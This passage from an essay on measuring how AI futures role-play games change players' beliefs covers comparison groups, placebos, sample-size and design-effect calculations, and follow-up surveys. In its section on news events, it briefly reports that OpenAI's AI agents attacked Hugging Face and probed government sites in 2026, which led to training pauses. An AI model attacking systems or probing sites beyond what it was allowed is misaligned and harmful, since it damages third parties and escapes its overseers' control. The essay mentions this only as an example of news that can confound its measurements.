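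A risk estimate combines beliefs of both kinds, so an organiser should ask about them separately. The questions could be how likely a company in a close race is to deploy an AI system that its own staff consider unsafe, and how likely such a system is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a player answers 40% and 20% before the game, which makes the risk 8% if such a race happens. Afterwards she answers 60% and 40%, which makes it 24%. She has watched several teams rush to deploy, so she may have good reason for the first change, provided that real companies would be under as much pressure as teams are on the last turn. That change alone would raise the risk to 12%. The other 12 points come from her new view of how dangerous an unsafe system is, but a dice roll decided how dangerous it was in the game.

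## Testing a game against a comparison group

A player may have good reasons for a new belief but might have reached it without the game anyway, through the news, a talk with colleagues or time to think. A survey of players alone can't distinguish these influences from the effects of the game.

A comparison group lets the organiser subtract changes in belief that would have happened without the game. Suppose players' average risk estimate rises from 15% to 25%, while that of similar people who did not play rises from 15% to 21% over the same weeks. Six of the ten points would probably have come anyway, so the organiser can attribute about four to the game. Randomly assigning people to play or not rules out self-selection.

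Subtracting the change in a comparison group can make a clear result doubtful. *DeliberationBench* (2026) measured people's views on policy questions before and after they talked to chatbots. Participants' views became more polarised, and the change easily passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But some participants had discussed an unrelated topic, and the difference between this control group and the others did not pass the threshold (p = 0.07). Without the control group, the researchers could have reported that the conversations polarised people.

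Some studies of communication about AI risk have no comparison group. In *The effectiveness of AI existential risk communication*, every participant received the same kind of intervention and answered questions before and after it, as at the Harvard book event.

### Waiting, reading or playing a slower game

The simplest comparison group is a waiting list. The organiser recruits twice as many people as she can seat, gives them all the first survey and randomly picks half to play this month. The rest play in three months, and everyone answers the second survey on the same day, before the second group plays. The difference between the two groups' answers measures the whole effect of attending, including the briefing, the debrief, the host's enthusiasm and an afternoon with people who take the subject seriously, but it doesn't show which of these mattered.

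The organiser should compare people by the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they turned up. If 50 people get a place now and 40 come, the ten absentees are probably among the least interested. Dropping them would mean comparing 40 keen players with a waiting list that still includes uninterested people. Suppose the average for all 50 rises four points more than the waiting list's. If the game did not affect the absentees, dividing by the share who came gives an average effect on those 40 of 4 / 0.8 = 5 points.

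To find out whether play itself matters, the organiser needs a comparison group that gets the same story without the role-play. They could write up what happened at one table, then have ten other people read the account and discuss it with the same facilitator for the same length of time. Both groups would learn about the same treaty, theft and ending, but only the players would have made the decisions.

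Comparing players with readers would test the Intelligence Rising facilitators' claim that playing conveys the size and speed of change better than abstract discussion does. It would also test an argument by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which makes the case for campaigning on everyday harms from AI. They argue that *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to much of the public because people underestimate exponential growth. If playing through the growth corrects that error, players' beliefs should change more than readers' beliefs.

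Researchers have used similar designs with chatbots. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), half the participants discussed conspiracy theories about an assassination attempt with a chatbot that presented evidence against them. A quarter read 15 facts about the attempt, and a quarter debated with the chatbot whether cats or dogs make better companions. The cats-or-dogs group shows the effect of chatting with a chatbot regardless of the subject. *The As-If Machine* (2026) likewise compares an interactive tool about policy risks with an expert's written scenario and an "interactive placebo".

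The placebo for an AI futures game could be a role-play of the same length about a river dispute. If its players also became more worried about AI, the cause might be that they knew the host was interested in AI risk. A simpler placebo only fills the time. In the registered trial *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, the control group watches a video about the Coase theorem, an idea from economics.

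Two versions of the game can also serve as comparison groups for each other. The designers of Intelligence Rising deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, so an organiser might want to know how much of a change in players' timelines comes from the script. The organiser could randomly assign tables to a game in which radically transformative AI arrives around 2030 or one in which it arrives around 2045, with the same teams, rules and facilitator. Suppose everyone starts with a median of 2040. If the fast tables end at 2033 and the slow ones at 2044, players are taking their dates from the script. If both end at 2035, the cause is something the sessions had in common, such as an argument about AI speeding up AI research.

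The closest published experiment used written forecasts. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to read that AI able to replace many workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no forecast. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the university's notice of their article, reading a forecast made people more concerned about unemployment on average, but did not change their support for a universal basic income, job retraining or limits on automation. The earlier dates generally did not worry people more than the later one.

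UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) found that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised people's worry about losing their jobs. The researchers suggest that this forecast may have seemed more credible. The slow version of a game therefore won't necessarily have the weaker effect. Players who dismiss AGI in 2030 as science fiction might take AGI in 2045 seriously.

### What shorter methods achieve

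The number of players a study needs depends on how large an effect the game might have. Controlled studies of shorter methods suggest that effects on beliefs about AI risk are often small.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short lead text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The control group read none. The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the rise was 0.31, or about 3% of the range. That rise was not statistically significant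 after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. So a player can become more worried about catastrophe without becoming less worried about privacy.

A single argument had little effect in a rougher poll by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 500 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and then answered again. Of these, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. For the genuine arguments, estimates rose by about 1.3 percentage points on average.

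One of the eleven arguments in the AI Impacts poll was a dummy, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the worst at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling, and its results looked much like the others'. Some of the movement in the poll may therefore be noise from people answering twice. In a smaller early round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. Players' estimates could similarly rise or fall depending on whether a facilitator mentions reasons for doubt in the debrief.

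Self-reports without a comparison group suggest much larger effects. Noah C. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for safe AI, showed people educational material about catastrophic AI risks. After viewing it for an average of three minutes, 79% said they had become more concerned. His material may have been more persuasive than the AI Impacts arguments, but demand effects could also explain much of the difference.

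AI experts' beliefs seem harder to change. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), experts read articles about AI safety and became slightly more concerned, but the data were too weak to show that the articles had an effect.

Chatbot conversations about conspiracy theories have had much larger effects. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), conversations in which a chatbot used evidence to argue against a conspiracy theory cut people's belief in it by about 20%. The Los Angeles Times' *AI can rescue people from conspiracy theory rabbit holes* (2024) reports that belief ratings fell by 1% in the control group, who discussed neutral topics with the chatbot.

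*Just the Facts* (2026) investigates why the conversations work. Belief fell by 9 to 12 points, about half a standard deviation, whether the chatbot said it would try to persuade people, framed the exchange as a debate or simply supplied facts and counterarguments. Only the version without facts may have had less than half the effect.

A game is unlikely to do as well. The people in these experiments believed specific claims that facts could contradict, but no such facts settle how likely an AI catastrophe is, and the events in a game are fictional.

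### Eight weeks of argument

Longer discussion does not necessarily change people's beliefs more. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The project recruited 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists in the subject who were concerned about it. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

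| Group | Risk at the start | Risk at the end | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | +0.18 |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | −0.29 |

These are the median estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. Each group's median moved less than half as far as it would have if the odds had doubled or halved.

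Even these small changes overstate the effect of the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the lack of movement. The institute found deeper differences in what the groups assumed. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The participants also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

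Their views on policy may have been closer than their estimates suggest. Many sceptics thought their estimates were worryingly high, and one wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance.

Scientists who have taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects report more belief change. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* classified about 34% of participants' answers as reporting that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% as reporting no change and 41% as "complicated". But these are recollections, and the scientists often had new experimental results to respond to.

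The institute chose participants who disagreed strongly, so officials who have never thought about AI risk might change their beliefs much more. But if a four-hour game appears to move specialists by 20 points, when eight weeks of argument moved similar people by about five, the organiser should check the survey before crediting the game.

### How many players a study needs

The calculation starts with the smallest effect the organiser wants to detect. Suppose this is 0.3 standard deviations. If players' risk estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, that is 7.5 points, slightly more than the average rise at the Harvard event.

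The study also needs enough statistical power, which is the probability that it will detect an effect of this size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With d = 0.3, each group needs about 175 people. *The As-If Machine* aimed for 300 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.23, for which the formula gives just under 300.

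This formula assumes that everyone's answers are independent, which is not true of players at the same table. If a tenth of the variation in their final answers lies between tables and the rest within them, the correlation between two players at one table is 0.1. The required number then grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (players per table − 1) × correlation

For tables of ten, this is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so each group needs about 330 people, or 34 games.

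A survey before the game can reduce the number of games each group needs, since some of the difference between players' final answers existed before they played. If the two surveys have a correlation of r, the number is multiplied by 1 − r². With r = 0.7, it falls from 34 games to 17. This assumes that the first survey predicts differences between tables as well as it predicts differences between individuals. If tables differ only because of what happened during play, the first survey can't predict those differences, and each group needs 25 games.

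| Calculation | People per group | Games per group |
|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | 175 | 18 |
| Players at a table influence one another | 333 | 34 |
| The same, with a first survey that also predicts differences between tables | 170 | 17 |
| The same, with a first survey that predicts only individual differences | 246 | 25 |

The last three rows apply when both groups sit at tables, as they would in a comparison of fast and slow games. People on a waiting list answer alone, so each person's answers provide more information. Even with the less helpful kind of first survey, 17 games and 170 people on a waiting list would be enough, though the organiser would then have to run another 17 games for the people who waited.

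The Intelligence Rising team ran 43 games in four years, or about 11 a year. At that rate, a comparison of fast and slow versions would take three to five years if players also took a survey before the game, and more than six if they didn't. RAND has run hundreds of its shorter exercises, so it could recruit enough players much sooner if it used the same scenario and questions throughout. Smaller teams could pool their results if they all randomly assigned players and used the same questions.

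Increasing session size from 10 to 40 players reduces the number of sessions needed by only about a third, if answers within a session still correlate at 0.1. With 40 players the design effect is 4.9, so each group needs about 860 people in 22 sessions.

Smaller effects quickly become impractical to detect. If playing raises estimates by 0.3 standard deviations and reading the same scenario raises them by 0.2, detecting the 0.1 difference takes nine times as many people as detecting the 0.3 effect. A team that can run only one study should therefore compare the game with a waiting list. Detecting an effect as small as the 1.3 points in the AI Impacts poll would take nearly 6,000 people per group, even if their answers were independent.

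### Three months later

A survey on the day of the game can't show whether a new belief lasts. A study that used chatbot conversations to reduce belief in conspiracy theories surveyed participants again after 10 days and two months, and the effect had not worn off. An organiser could survey players at the end of the debrief, then again after 10 days and three months.

Three months also gives players time to act on what they learned. People on the waiting list must wait at least that long to play, since they stop being a comparison group once they have played. The organiser should report how many people in each group answered each time, because the groups are no longer comparable if 90% of the waiting list but only 60% of the players reply after three months.

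The follow-up should measure behaviour as well as opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that studies in other fields show that effects on attitudes and on behaviour do not always match, but that research on AI persuasion had almost entirely measured attitudes. The study therefore measured political actions as well as attitudes to a petition, and found that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on those actions.

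For a game, the best measures are actions that the organiser can observe and that could go in either direction:

- Each person receives £20 to divide between an AI safety charity, a charity that promotes the use of AI in medicine and a food bank.
- Each person can sign a petition for stricter regulation of AI, a petition for lighter regulation, or neither.
- Each official can request a further briefing on AI or on another emergency, such as a pandemic.

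Anonymous codes can link these choices to people's survey answers without revealing who made them. For officials, the organiser can also check whether their agency has added an AI incident to its emergency plans. If the Intelligence Rising facilitators are right that information alone does not change what governments do, then after three months players' opinions might differ from those of people on the waiting list, but the two groups' agencies might have similar plans.

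### When the news changes everyone's mind

People see more news during a longer follow-up. Suppose an organiser surveyed 100 people at the start of July 2026, had half of them play on 8 July and surveyed everyone again on 8 October.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how this happened. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). By late September, it had announced a broader pause (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, September 2026).

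A player who had forgotten the game might well still have become more worried about AI that summer. Suppose the players' average risk estimate rose from 10% to 22%, while the average for people on the waiting list rose from 10% to 19%. Without a waiting list, an organiser would have credited the game with the players' full rise of 12 percentage points, instead of the 3-point difference between the two groups' increases.

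Campaigners were also using the Hugging Face attack. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which summarises focus groups the consultancy held in late July and August, recommends a message that begins with current problems such as jobs and privacy, continues with the attack and ends with future catastrophes. Players in Intelligence Rising also tended to move from privacy to catastrophe, so people who had never played could have encountered a similar story.

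Random assignment means that the news reaches both groups, but it may still affect them differently. Someone who has played the part of a rogue AI may follow the story more closely or find it more alarming. That would be a real effect of the game, but the same game might not have changed the player's mind in a summer without the attack. An organiser can look for such differences by spreading the games over a year and drawing lots separately each month, so that every month has its own players and waiting list.

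Opinion also drifts without a dramatic event. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year, and from 30% to 20% among people under 30. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), the share who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. If a team compared its 2026 players with people it had surveyed in 2024, it would mistake some of this drift for an effect of the game, so the comparison group has to answer in the same weeks as the players.

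News can also change players' beliefs before they play, which leaves a game less to change. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in October that 64% of Americans polled said AI was developing too fast. Only the other 36% could move to that answer after a game, which is another reason to ask about specific measures instead.
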